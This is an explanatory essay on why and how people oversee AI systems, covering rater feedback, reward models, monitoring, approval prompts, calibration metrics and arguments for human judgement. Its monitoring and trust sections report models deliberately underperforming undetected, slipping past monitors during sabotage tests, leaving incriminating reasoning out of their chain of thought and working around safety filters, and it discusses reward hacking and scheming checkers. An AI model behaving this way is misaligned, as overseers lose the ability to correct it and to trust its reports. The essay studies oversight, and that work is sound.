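# Human judgement in the oversight of AI: why keep it, and how well it works

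## What human oversight of AI is, and how judgement is measured

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to monitor, evaluate, guide or stop an AI system during its training or use. Examples include a paid rater picking the better of two chatbot answers, an engineer reading a command before a program runs it, and a company deciding not to release a model. All of these rely on human judgement, but AI systems now beat unaided people at a growing number of the tasks involved. This has led to disagreement about whether to strengthen human judgement, combine it with machine judgement or hand the checking over to machines.

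In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Under this definition, someone is deliberately given the job of watching what a system does and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law require it. They measure oversight's success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of the system's harms. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is providing real-time oversight. A designer who watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the system is providing systemic oversight, and a hospital officer who uses patient reports to order retraining is providing compliance oversight. An overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. This definition concerns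 systems in use, but AI safety researchers also count the people whose ratings shape a system during training as overseers.

### Where human judgement enters

Suppose someone asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs commands on its user's computer, to free some disk space. The agent answers that a folder holds only temporary files and proposes a command to delete it. People have had several chances to shape that answer before the user reads it.

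OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company drafts its public document on model behaviour. The people who revise it look at public complaints, failures found in testing, and passages that reasonable readers interpret differently. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. For some decisions, the document lists considerations to weigh: avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, sparing the user bad surprises, and still finishing the job reasonably fast. OpenAI then trains models to follow the document and uses a set of scenarios to test whether they do. Models don't always follow it, because training can lag behind a revision, and a model can learn to produce the right output for the wrong reason and then behave wrongly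 in a new situation.

Ratings carry human judgement into the model more directly. A rater sees two answers to the same request (say, one that deletes the folder at once and one that first lists its contents) and picks the better one. The method became standard with InstructGPT, the system that Ouyang, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, introduced. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for it, after a screening test, to write model answers and to rank the system's outputs. From such rankings the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The scores have to predict the raters' choices:

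P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model until it produces answers with high scores. The effect was large enough that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Through this training, a rater's verdict also affects answers the rater never sees. If raters reliably like answers that sound sure about what is in a folder, the model learns to sound sure.

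Some raters check facts instead of choosing between answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), each rater saw a user's request, the AI's response and one sentence from that response to check. After searching the web, the rater marked the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not needing a source, or said they could not tell. Raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. Developers can use such verdicts in training, evaluation or monitoring.

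Before a model is released, people judge it as a whole, mostly from test results, to decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports tests in realistic browsing and office environments for problems such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. It also reports attacks by human testers who tried to provoke unsafe answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows how much still depends on judgement after the tests have run. Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held that view "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's biological safeguards. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version without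 safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to separate strong models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers also contributed to the launch decision.

Once a model is in use, another program usually checks its work first. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all of Astra's external use that involves tools, and uses the findings as a layer of protection and to guide further training. At Anthropic, monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Staff could not find cases that rare by reading everything. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports the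 same conclusion from a researcher's analysis of an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models: agents generate more activity than people can realistically monitor without more AI. But the monitors also have limits. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could also underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

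The user comes last, and can approve or refuse a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the older default of the company's coding agent, in which the user saw a prompt for every file change and shell command. If the user refused, the agent had to find another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans and approve commands with little scrutiny.

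Anthropic then tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so people with something to lose might do better. These limitations are less likely to explain the decline over a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user for approvals after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

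### The problem, and the terms for it

At each of these points, people increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced, and there is more of it to review because agents speed up production. Jain and colleagues' individual raters were right about 75.1% of sentences, while the AI that did the same job was right about 87.7%. The gap can look wider among experts. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports a 2026 preprint in which the best model found 96% of the errors planted in reports of medical trials, where human reviewers had found 27%. That comparison favours the model, because the human figure comes from a 2008 study in which nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first fatal one. Where people's verdicts are used in training, Jain and colleagues warn that once people can no longer evaluate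 a system reliably, their feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading claims or flattery. The model then gets better at passing the check, which makes the check less informative.

Amplified oversight, often called scalable oversight, is the attempt to use AI to help people supervise AI systems that may exceed them in ability. One goal is complementarity, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. An AI's help can improve a checker's accuracy without achieving this. If the checker goes from 75% to 85% with help from an AI that scores 88% by itself, the AI alone is still more accurate. Complementarity also requires the human to be right on some cases where the AI is wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 dangerous commands that the automated check let through.

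People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice when one would have done better without it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. A user over-relies if they know that a folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts but approve its deletion because the AI agent sounded sure. A user under-relies if they refuse to delete temporary files that the agent has correctly identified. To tell these errors apart, an experimenter has to know what the person would have decided alone, and usually finds out by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Final accuracy is not enough to distinguish them, because a person who accepts all advice can get the same score as one who rejects good and bad advice alike.

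### From dividing the work to extending the mind

The idea that people and machines are good at different things is much older than present AI systems. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each did better. Machines were better at working fast, applying force, repeating routine tasks, computing and doing many things at once. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering things over long periods, reasoning inductively and, last on the list, exercising judgement. Designers took from this the rule that each task should go to whichever did it better. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the list as evidence of how long people have worked on the problem, and adds that they have learnt little from their mistakes since. An inherent weakness of the rule is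 that it leaves people with only what machines cannot yet do, which is less than it was in 1951. Pattern perception, for example, stopped being a human advantage some time ago.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of early American computer science, proposed a closer partnership between people and computers than a division of tasks. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported timing his own working day and finding that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that part while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and evaluated the results. He expected the partnership to be temporary because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, but he would not say whether it would last ten years or five hundred. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*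 (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person together with their language, tools, methods and training as the system to be designed. He argued that a change in any of these changes what the person can think. To show the effect of a worse tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much more slowly people wrote. His approach leaves open the empirical question of whether each new tool helps people judge better or only work faster.

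### Measuring a judge

Measuring a checker's judgement takes more than the share of correct verdicts, because the checker's confidence determines whether an answer passes or somebody looks it up. Two properties of confidence matter. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In the usual example, given by Koch (2026) in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

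Here two invented checkers read the same ten statements from an AI and give the probability that each is true.

| Statement | In fact | Checker A | Checker B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | true | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | true | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | true | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | true | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | true | 70% | 90% |
| 7 | true | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | false | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | false | 70% | 60% |
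| 10 | false | 70% | 60% |

Checker A gives every statement 70%, and seven of the ten are true, so A is perfectly calibrated. But A's ratings don't help find the errors, because anyone who knew that this AI is right seven times in ten could have given the same ratings without reading the statements. Checker B is less well calibrated, because all of the statements B rated 90% are true and only a quarter of those B rated 60% are. Yet someone who looks up only the four statements B rated 60% will find all three errors.

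Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. To calculate it, one groups the judgements by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that proved true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A has a single group and no gap, so A's ECE is 0. B's is 0.6 × |0.90 − 1.00| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.25| = 0.20. The result depends on the grouping. If all ten of B's judgements are put in one group, average confidence is 78% and 70% proved true, so the error drops to 0.08.

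AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that the checker gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Seven true and three false statements make 21 pairs. A ties on all of them and scores 10.5/21 = 0.5, the score expected from guessing. B ranks 18 pairs correctly and ties on 3, for a score of 19.5/21 = 0.93. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so if B had written 20% and 10% in place of 90% and 60%, the AUROC would still be 0.93, but the calibration would be terrible.

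The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

- Checker A: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
- Checker B: (6 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.13

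The badly calibrated checker, B, therefore gets the better score, and splitting the score into parts shows why. Both checkers start from 0.21, the score for giving every statement the overall rate of 70%. Poor calibration adds 0.055 to B's score, and sorting the statements into groups that really differ subtracts 0.135, so B scores 0.21 + 0.055 − 0.135 = 0.13. Both adjustments are zero for A, so its score stays at 0.21.

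B's fault is also the easier one to repair. With a long enough record of B's judgements, one could read every "90%" as 100% and every "60%" as 25%, and B's Brier score would fall to 0.075. No relabelling can help A, whose numbers carry no information about which statements are false. (Ten judgements are far too few for this in practice, since one different outcome would move every figure.)

The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built answered each question up to 50 times and used the share of answers that agreed as its measure of confidence. It judged 60.5% of sentences correctly when its confidence was 62% or lower, compared with 87.7% overall, so its confidence helped to locate its errors. Koch describes an experiment with 301 participants by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which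 were correct.

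## Reasons for keeping human judgement in oversight

An AI fact-checker that outperforms the average rater removes the simplest reason for employing raters. Jain and colleagues built such a checker but still expect people to remain necessary, because people and machines make different errors, people are the authority on what people want, and an AI checker might not be trustworthy. Legal and political philosophers add that anyone subject to a serious decision deserves a decision-maker who can answer for it. Only some of these reasons would disappear if machines became more accurate than people at everything.

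### Different errors

A company that uses one AI model to check another might add a human checker on these grounds:

1. An AI checker can't catch a mistake that it would make itself.
2. AI models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.
3. People make different mistakes.
4. So people will catch some mistakes that AI checkers miss.

There is good evidence that AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at tests in which one model, the judge, marks other models' answers. When the judge and another model agreed on a wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Every judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own provider.

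Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts *n* judges whose errors correlate at ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same correlation, even an unlimited supply of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among high-accuracy frontier models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another until Hossain and colleagues accounted for the shared errors.

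Switching to another kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. However, the paper counts disagreement with human raters as error, and it lists unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the raters as possible causes. The human label may therefore have been debatable for some of the shared errors.

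*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people's errors with those of two models on safety-relevant questions. Human and model errors overlapped, with a correlation of 0.41, but less than the two models' errors overlapped with each other, at 0.60. The study deliberately used tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which left people more room to contribute than easier tasks would have.

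One objection is that people have fewer errors to correct as AI improves. The opportunity (the share of cases on which the human is right and the AI is wrong) can never exceed the AI's error rate. That limit is 12.3% for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, and would be 0.5% for a checker that was right 99.5% of the time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, even though the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that the argument from catching errors "will wear thin as technology evolves".

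A small blind spot in a checker can do a lot of damage through reward hacking, in which training pushes a model towards answers that the checker wrongly passes. Even if the blind spot affects only half a percent of ordinary answers, it could affect a large share of the trained model's answers. Jain and colleagues suggest that a human-AI team might resist reward hacking better, because two checkers are harder to exploit at once if their blind spots differ. They also point out that AI ability is "jagged", so a model that beats people in a field overall may still do unexpectedly badly on particular problems within it.

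Another reason to keep human judgement is that an AI model used as a second opinion may share the first model's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. If that continues, a second model will become less useful as an independent check, while errors become harder for people to spot. The finding doesn't show that people would catch the errors models share, since they may miss them too, for the same reasons or different ones.

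*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that humans have a more durable advantage. It claims that experienced people respond to the important features of a situation in ways no rule-book can capture, because if the rules could be written down, someone would probably have programmed them into the machine. This argument seems weak when applied to present AI. Language models learn many skills from examples without anyone writing down the rules, so they may be able to learn a skill even if it is hard to codify.

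### Authority over values

Oversight is supposed to make AI systems do what people want. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as a slice of the data on which people are by definition more accurate than any AI. If someone prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one, an AI can't correct them about it. They also argue that preferences change and that new situations arise which past data doesn't cover. They conclude that developers will have to keep consulting people, however good AI raters become at predicting what people have wanted so far.

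The definition makes people authorities only on their own preferences. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers were authorities on what they themselves liked. When they guessed what a stranger would find helpful, they were making a prediction, and a machine can compete with people at that. The argument is therefore a better reason to ask the people an AI system affects than to hire raters to stand in for them.

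Even people's reports about themselves may be poor evidence of what they want on reflection. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for AI that mirrors human reasoning, describes a more demanding target, which is the decision you would make with enough time and information. Suppose a hurried rater's choice matches the one she would make after a day's thought 70% of the time, and an AI's prediction matches it 85% of the time. Anyone who wants to act on her considered preference should then follow the AI's prediction over her own hurried answer.

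But somebody has to establish the 85% figure by giving people the day to think, asking them what they concluded and comparing their answers with the predictions. Somebody has to repeat this as values change or new situations come up. So if the objection succeeds, developers could ask people less often, but they would have to ask them more carefully. Jain and colleagues note that developers already use human judgements to train and evaluate AI raters. In Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges answers against written principles, people still have to write the principles.

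Another reply is that a choice can give consent as well as reveal a preference. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing majority voting with a language model, even one that captures political preferences in finer detail than a ballot can. It argues that political legitimacy comes from informed consent, and that citizens couldn't verify whether the model had treated everyone's input equally. The model could also produce a plausible justification for whatever it chose, so its stated reasons would be poor evidence of how it had chosen. The paper acknowledges that people rationalise their choices too, and that good outcomes also matter in politics.

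*Position* includes survey questions that distinguish between these two replies. Respondents imagine several AIs that are equally accurate at matching the decisions the respondents would make themselves with enough time and information. They then say which AI they would rather rely on to decide, for example, which dying patient should get the last ventilator or whom a missile should target. Because the AIs are equally accurate, a preference for one must come from something else, such as wanting to adjust in advance how it decides.

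### Trust in the checker

Jain and colleagues also worry that future AI systems might scheme, pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate, and might sabotage the rating process. An AI checker is the same kind of system as the AI it checks, so the same suspicion applies to it. People scheme too, but institutions have far more experience of deciding which people to trust and guarding against those who prove untrustworthy. Nobody should therefore fully trust AI raters until people can monitor them better. In 2025 the worry was mostly speculation about future systems, but GPT-6 Astra's undetected underperformance in OpenAI's tests has since made it more concrete.

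Many of the safeguards used on people work badly on AI. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment relies on the low chance that both clerks are dishonest. If two copies of one model sign instead, any hidden fault in the first is also in the second. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that even a model from another company may not be as independent as a second clerk. The threat of dismissal or prison also has no obvious equivalent for AI.

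People are easy to fool, and a human check that rarely works could be worse than none if everyone else becomes less careful because of it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research in which people became complacent and showed automation bias, the habit of favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when they kept formal authority over the decision. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, raters assisted by an AI corrected fewer of its errors than unassisted raters did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation also weakens the skills it requires, so overseers are least prepared for the rare events in which they matter most. Governments rely heavily on human oversight, which *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) calls a centrepiece of efforts around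 the world to regulate government algorithms.

Human oversight can be defended without requiring a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who has to click "approve" on every output, and does so without real judgement, isn't an overseer. Someone who monitors the system and can step in, without taking part in each decision, may oversee it better. On this view, people should spend less time approving outputs and more time controlling the checks. They could choose which models check which others, plant known errors to see whether the checkers find them, and keep the power to switch the system off. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring how well overseers perform and leaving whatever a program can verify to automated checks, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that need judgement.

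This reply addresses rubber-stamping better than deception, because a capable deceiver might also learn to recognise planted errors. Shi and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish how human and AI judgement will combine once systems are superhuman. The argument from trust gives a good reason to want an outside check on AI checkers, but whether people can provide one is an open question.

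### Legitimacy and accountability

The reasons so far concern the quality of the check. A different argument starts from the person on the receiving end of a decision:

1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects another person owes that person proper consideration, and reasons that they can challenge.
2. Only someone who can understand a challenge, take the blame and change the decision can meet this obligation.
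3. AI systems can't do these things.
4. So a person has to answer for the decision.

*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of an applicant who gets a decision from a computer and probably can't ask it for its reasons. Even if the applicant gets an intelligible explanation, blaming a computer is useless, and it may be unclear whom to petition instead. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe the people they decide about "duties of consideration", which govern both what they believe about someone and how they act on it, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the question of whether a system should have power over people at all comes before the question of how fairly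 it uses that power.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson go further and argue that some decisions need a human judge even if a machine would judge more accurately. They say that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind, so that judge and judged could in principle swap places, which they call role-reversibility. A juror can look at the defendant and think that it could have been them, but a machine can't be put on trial. By this standard, the legal system won't be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle.

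Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the argument that judges must be people who could themselves be judged. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that this role-reversibility matters among human judges, but only because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if its purpose is to restrain cruelty, a machine that is reliably not cruel would serve that purpose without ever facing trial.

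In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for a general legal right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects. He concludes that none supports such a right and instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". One of his worries is that human review can add more errors than it removes. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. An essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, describes a hypothetical appeals process for school grades that mostly wealthy parents use. If human reviewers raise low grades that those parents' children deserved,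 the total number of errors goes up.

The two sides disagree less directly than their conclusions suggest, because they focus on different decisions. Huq is writing about high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare, hiring and bail. He leaves out many of the matters that now go to trial, which are Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example. He also says that machines should not make ethically or morally charged judgements, but it is hard to decide which judgements those are. Solove and Matsumi (2024) would include a great many. They agree that people often review algorithmic output badly, but argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle. They add that relying on what can be put into numbers changes the nature of the decision.

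Saying that a person must answer for a decision also doesn't imply that a person must make it. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday praise and blame from accountability frameworks, the rules by which institutions reward or punish conduct. A benefits agency could let a machine decide every claim and still have a director who answers for the system, a body that hears complaints and a duty to pay compensation. That would satisfy the conclusion of the argument stated above only if the director had the power to change the system, since otherwise the agency would just be providing someone to blame.

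*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque rule by humans is wrong because it leads the rulers to violate obligations and rights. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the same way, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and critics need new grounds for objecting to rule by algorithm. But if an algorithm can't breach a duty to the public, one could also conclude that someone who can should be answerable for its decisions.

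*AllotNet* (2026) describes a compromise for humanitarian aid, in which the system ranks households and queues them for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person sets the ranking weights, can veto the results and is available when people ask why. The rule deliberately treats rejections more strictly than acceptances, because a wrong rejection deprives somebody of aid. Huq's case against human review applies here too, since a reviewer who wrongly accepts one household may take aid from a needier one when the budget is fixed. But the rule avoids the problem of the wealthy parents, because a household doesn't have to complain before a person looks at its case.

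### What survives if the machine is more accurate

These arguments contain two kinds of reason. An accuracy-based reason for human judgement is that it makes the verdict more likely to be correct. An authority-based reason is that certain people have the right to give the verdict, or have to answer for it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether anything would be lost by leaving people out if everyone knew the AI was right in every case.

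The argument from different errors fails this test completely, because there are no errors left to catch. The argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which defends human control without appealing to moral or political values, fails it too. Under its proposal, people accept an AI's recommendations by default where the AI has proved reliable, and a human arbiter handles conflicting signals and cases outside the AI's domain. The arbiter therefore has less to do as the AI proves reliable in more areas.

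In the imaginary case, part of the argument from values would still hold. People's statements would no longer be needed as evidence of what they want, but their consent would still matter. The argument from legitimacy would also hold for anyone who accepts that decision-makers owe people an answer, whatever their error rate. The argument from trust is harder to classify because it doesn't require people to be better raters than the AI, but it does depend on nobody yet being able to verify that the AI is honest, a problem the imaginary case assumes is solved.

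Jain and colleagues write that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, there is little rationale for keeping people in most decision-making loops. This is true if the reasons for keeping them are about accuracy. Authority-based reasons would still justify some human roles, though probably fewer than people hold now. They don't justify paying strangers to check dates and population figures, for example. The effect on a society of removing people from most of its decisions is a further argument. If a human judge makes more mistakes than a machine would, preserving everyone's right to a human judge harms the people affected by the extra mistakes. Much of the disagreement between Huq and the defenders of role-reversibility is over how many extra mistakes that right is worth.

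### A frightened patient

Suppose a woman opens a scan report late at night and reads that she may have a tumour. She asks her hospital's chatbot whether she is going to die. The chatbot could give her the survival rate for the most likely diagnosis, or it could tell her that no one can know without further tests and ask whether anyone is with her. The hospital's staff disagree about which answer it should give. Each reason for keeping human judgement involves a different person in this example.

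| Reason | Person | Task | Does the role outlast a chatbot that knows more medicine than any doctor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different errors | Cancer specialist | Check the survival rate and whether it fits her case | No |
| Values | The patient | Say how much she wants to know | Yes |
| Trust | Outside auditor | Look for signs that the chatbot misleads patients or its monitors | Until someone can verify the chatbot's honesty another way |
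| Legitimacy | Senior hospital official | Approve the policy, explain it and change it if it is wrong | Yes |

Checking a survival rate takes a specialist's knowledge, but the patient has authority over how much she wants to hear tonight. If the hospital required a specialist to approve every message, its figures might improve, but she could be waiting until morning. Even if the figures were perfect, she could still have a complaint. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that a system may recommend statistically sound care yet leave the patient unable to understand or contest the trade-off behind it.

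The auditor would look for a problem that neither of them could see from one conversation. If the developer trained the chatbot on patients' ratings, and frightened patients rate comforting answers highly, the chatbot may have learnt to comfort people who needed to go to hospital that night, and each of those patients might have been satisfied with the answer.

The question "Do you want to know the survival rate?" is alarming, and some patients would infer from it that the rate is low. The chatbot might do better to predict from a patient's messages what she would want after some thought. This is the most sympathetic form of the objection to relying on stated preferences. If the hospital allows such predictions, it needs to ask patients afterwards whether the chatbot guessed right, and the official needs to be able to tell a patient why the chatbot guessed instead of asking.

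## Augmenting people or replacing them

Augmentation means using AI to improve the judgement of people who still make the decisions, while replacement means letting AI make the judgement instead. An AI company that wants to catch more errors in its model's output could buy software that helps its reviewers trace claims to their sources, or an AI checker that lets it employ fewer reviewers. The reasons for keeping human judgement don't settle how much to spend on each, because someone can believe that people should keep certain decisions and still doubt that better tools will help them decide well.

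Supporters of augmentation generally expect machines to take over a lot of intellectual work, including checking. Their case is mainly about the years before that happens, when people will be deciding how fast to build AI and how far to trust it. Mistakes in those decisions could be hard to undo.

### Using AI to improve human reasoning

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published much of this case. Its paper *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) uses "epistemics" to mean how people and societies find things out and decide what to believe. It argues that most of the risk of AI taking control from people comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want that outcome, so if it happened, a likely reason would be that they had underestimated the danger. The author guesses that the probability of a takeover would more than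 halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

The guess depends on people acting on what they believe. Two companies could understand a danger perfectly and still race towards it, each expecting the other to go ahead. Better forecasts would then help only if they made it easier for the companies to agree to stop, or for a government to stop them.

The essay also argues that early choices about these tools could last. People who reason badly have trouble telling which methods would improve their reasoning, so a poor start can sustain itself. And people accept an impartial method more readily before they know whose side it will favour. A minister might fund a forecasting system this year, then cut its budget once it predicts that her main policy will fail. The essay presents these arguments as plausible but less solid than the argument that good reasoning about AI matters.

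Without such efforts, AI may get better at building things faster than it gets better at helping people understand the world. A programmer can find out within seconds whether a program runs, but someone who recommends a strategy towards a rival country may wait ten years for the outcome, and even then can't tell what another strategy would have achieved. Developers therefore have a clear signal for training AI to write programs, but rarely have one for training it to recommend strategies. Forethought favours projects that specifically speed up understanding, such as experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when nobody can easily check the answer.

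Elicit, a company whose software helps people search and interpret scientific papers, has a similar aim. In *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, which began as a talk in October 2025, Elicit's chief executive asks how people's ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it. He separates projects that "raise the floor" by improving everyone's reasoning, such as better fact-checks on social media, from projects that "raise the ceiling" by letting people reason better than anyone does now. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model needs the second kind.

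The programme is still small. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered each participant $25,000 to $50,000 to spend twelve weeks on pilot tools. Several of those projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. Supporters have published mostly arguments and designs, so their case rests more on how plausible those are than on measured improvements in important decisions.

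### Two proposed tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a tool that tracks how reliable public figures are. Suppose the head of an AI company says in March that it will publish a safety report before its next release. The tool would work roughly as follows:

1. It collects her past public statements.
2. It picks out specific claims, dates them and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises. The safety report is a promise.
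3. A language model checks the facts against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what she did and when.
4. The tool combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim, which readers can open to see how it reached them.

A journalist could then see that someone usually gets facts right but often fails to keep promises. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and many readers could share the result. A tool that checks everything a person reads for misleading rhetoric would be harder to afford. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per sentence, an hour's reading would use three million tokens, which would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds.

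Some public figures would respond to the ratings by making vaguer claims or deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so the designers suggest averaging over the plausible meanings of a vague claim and recording who deletes things. People with poor ratings would also have a reason to attack the tool or promote a rival that rates them more favourably. A reader who glances at a rating without opening it lets an AI judge whom to believe, so the tool can replace some readers' judgement even if it augments that of others.

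The second tool, from Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), automates scenario planning, in which people work through several ways that events might unfold. Suppose an official wants to know what would happen if her country required a licence for very large AI training runs. The system first asks her about details she left open, such as how large a run must be to need a licence, or varies them itself. It then identifies the main actors, here perhaps the companies, the regulator and rival governments. Language models play these actors, and another model, the "game master", judges the effects of their actions. The system plays the scenario out hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and at which points a small change made a large difference. She can also ask what would happen under another rule.

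A biased game master would distort all of this. If it consistently underestimates how quickly companies find loopholes, all three hundred runs will repeat the mistake, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, so Forethought suggests testing the method on past events with models that have seen only older data, though it accepts that this would not fully settle whether the scenarios capture real causes or are merely coherent stories.

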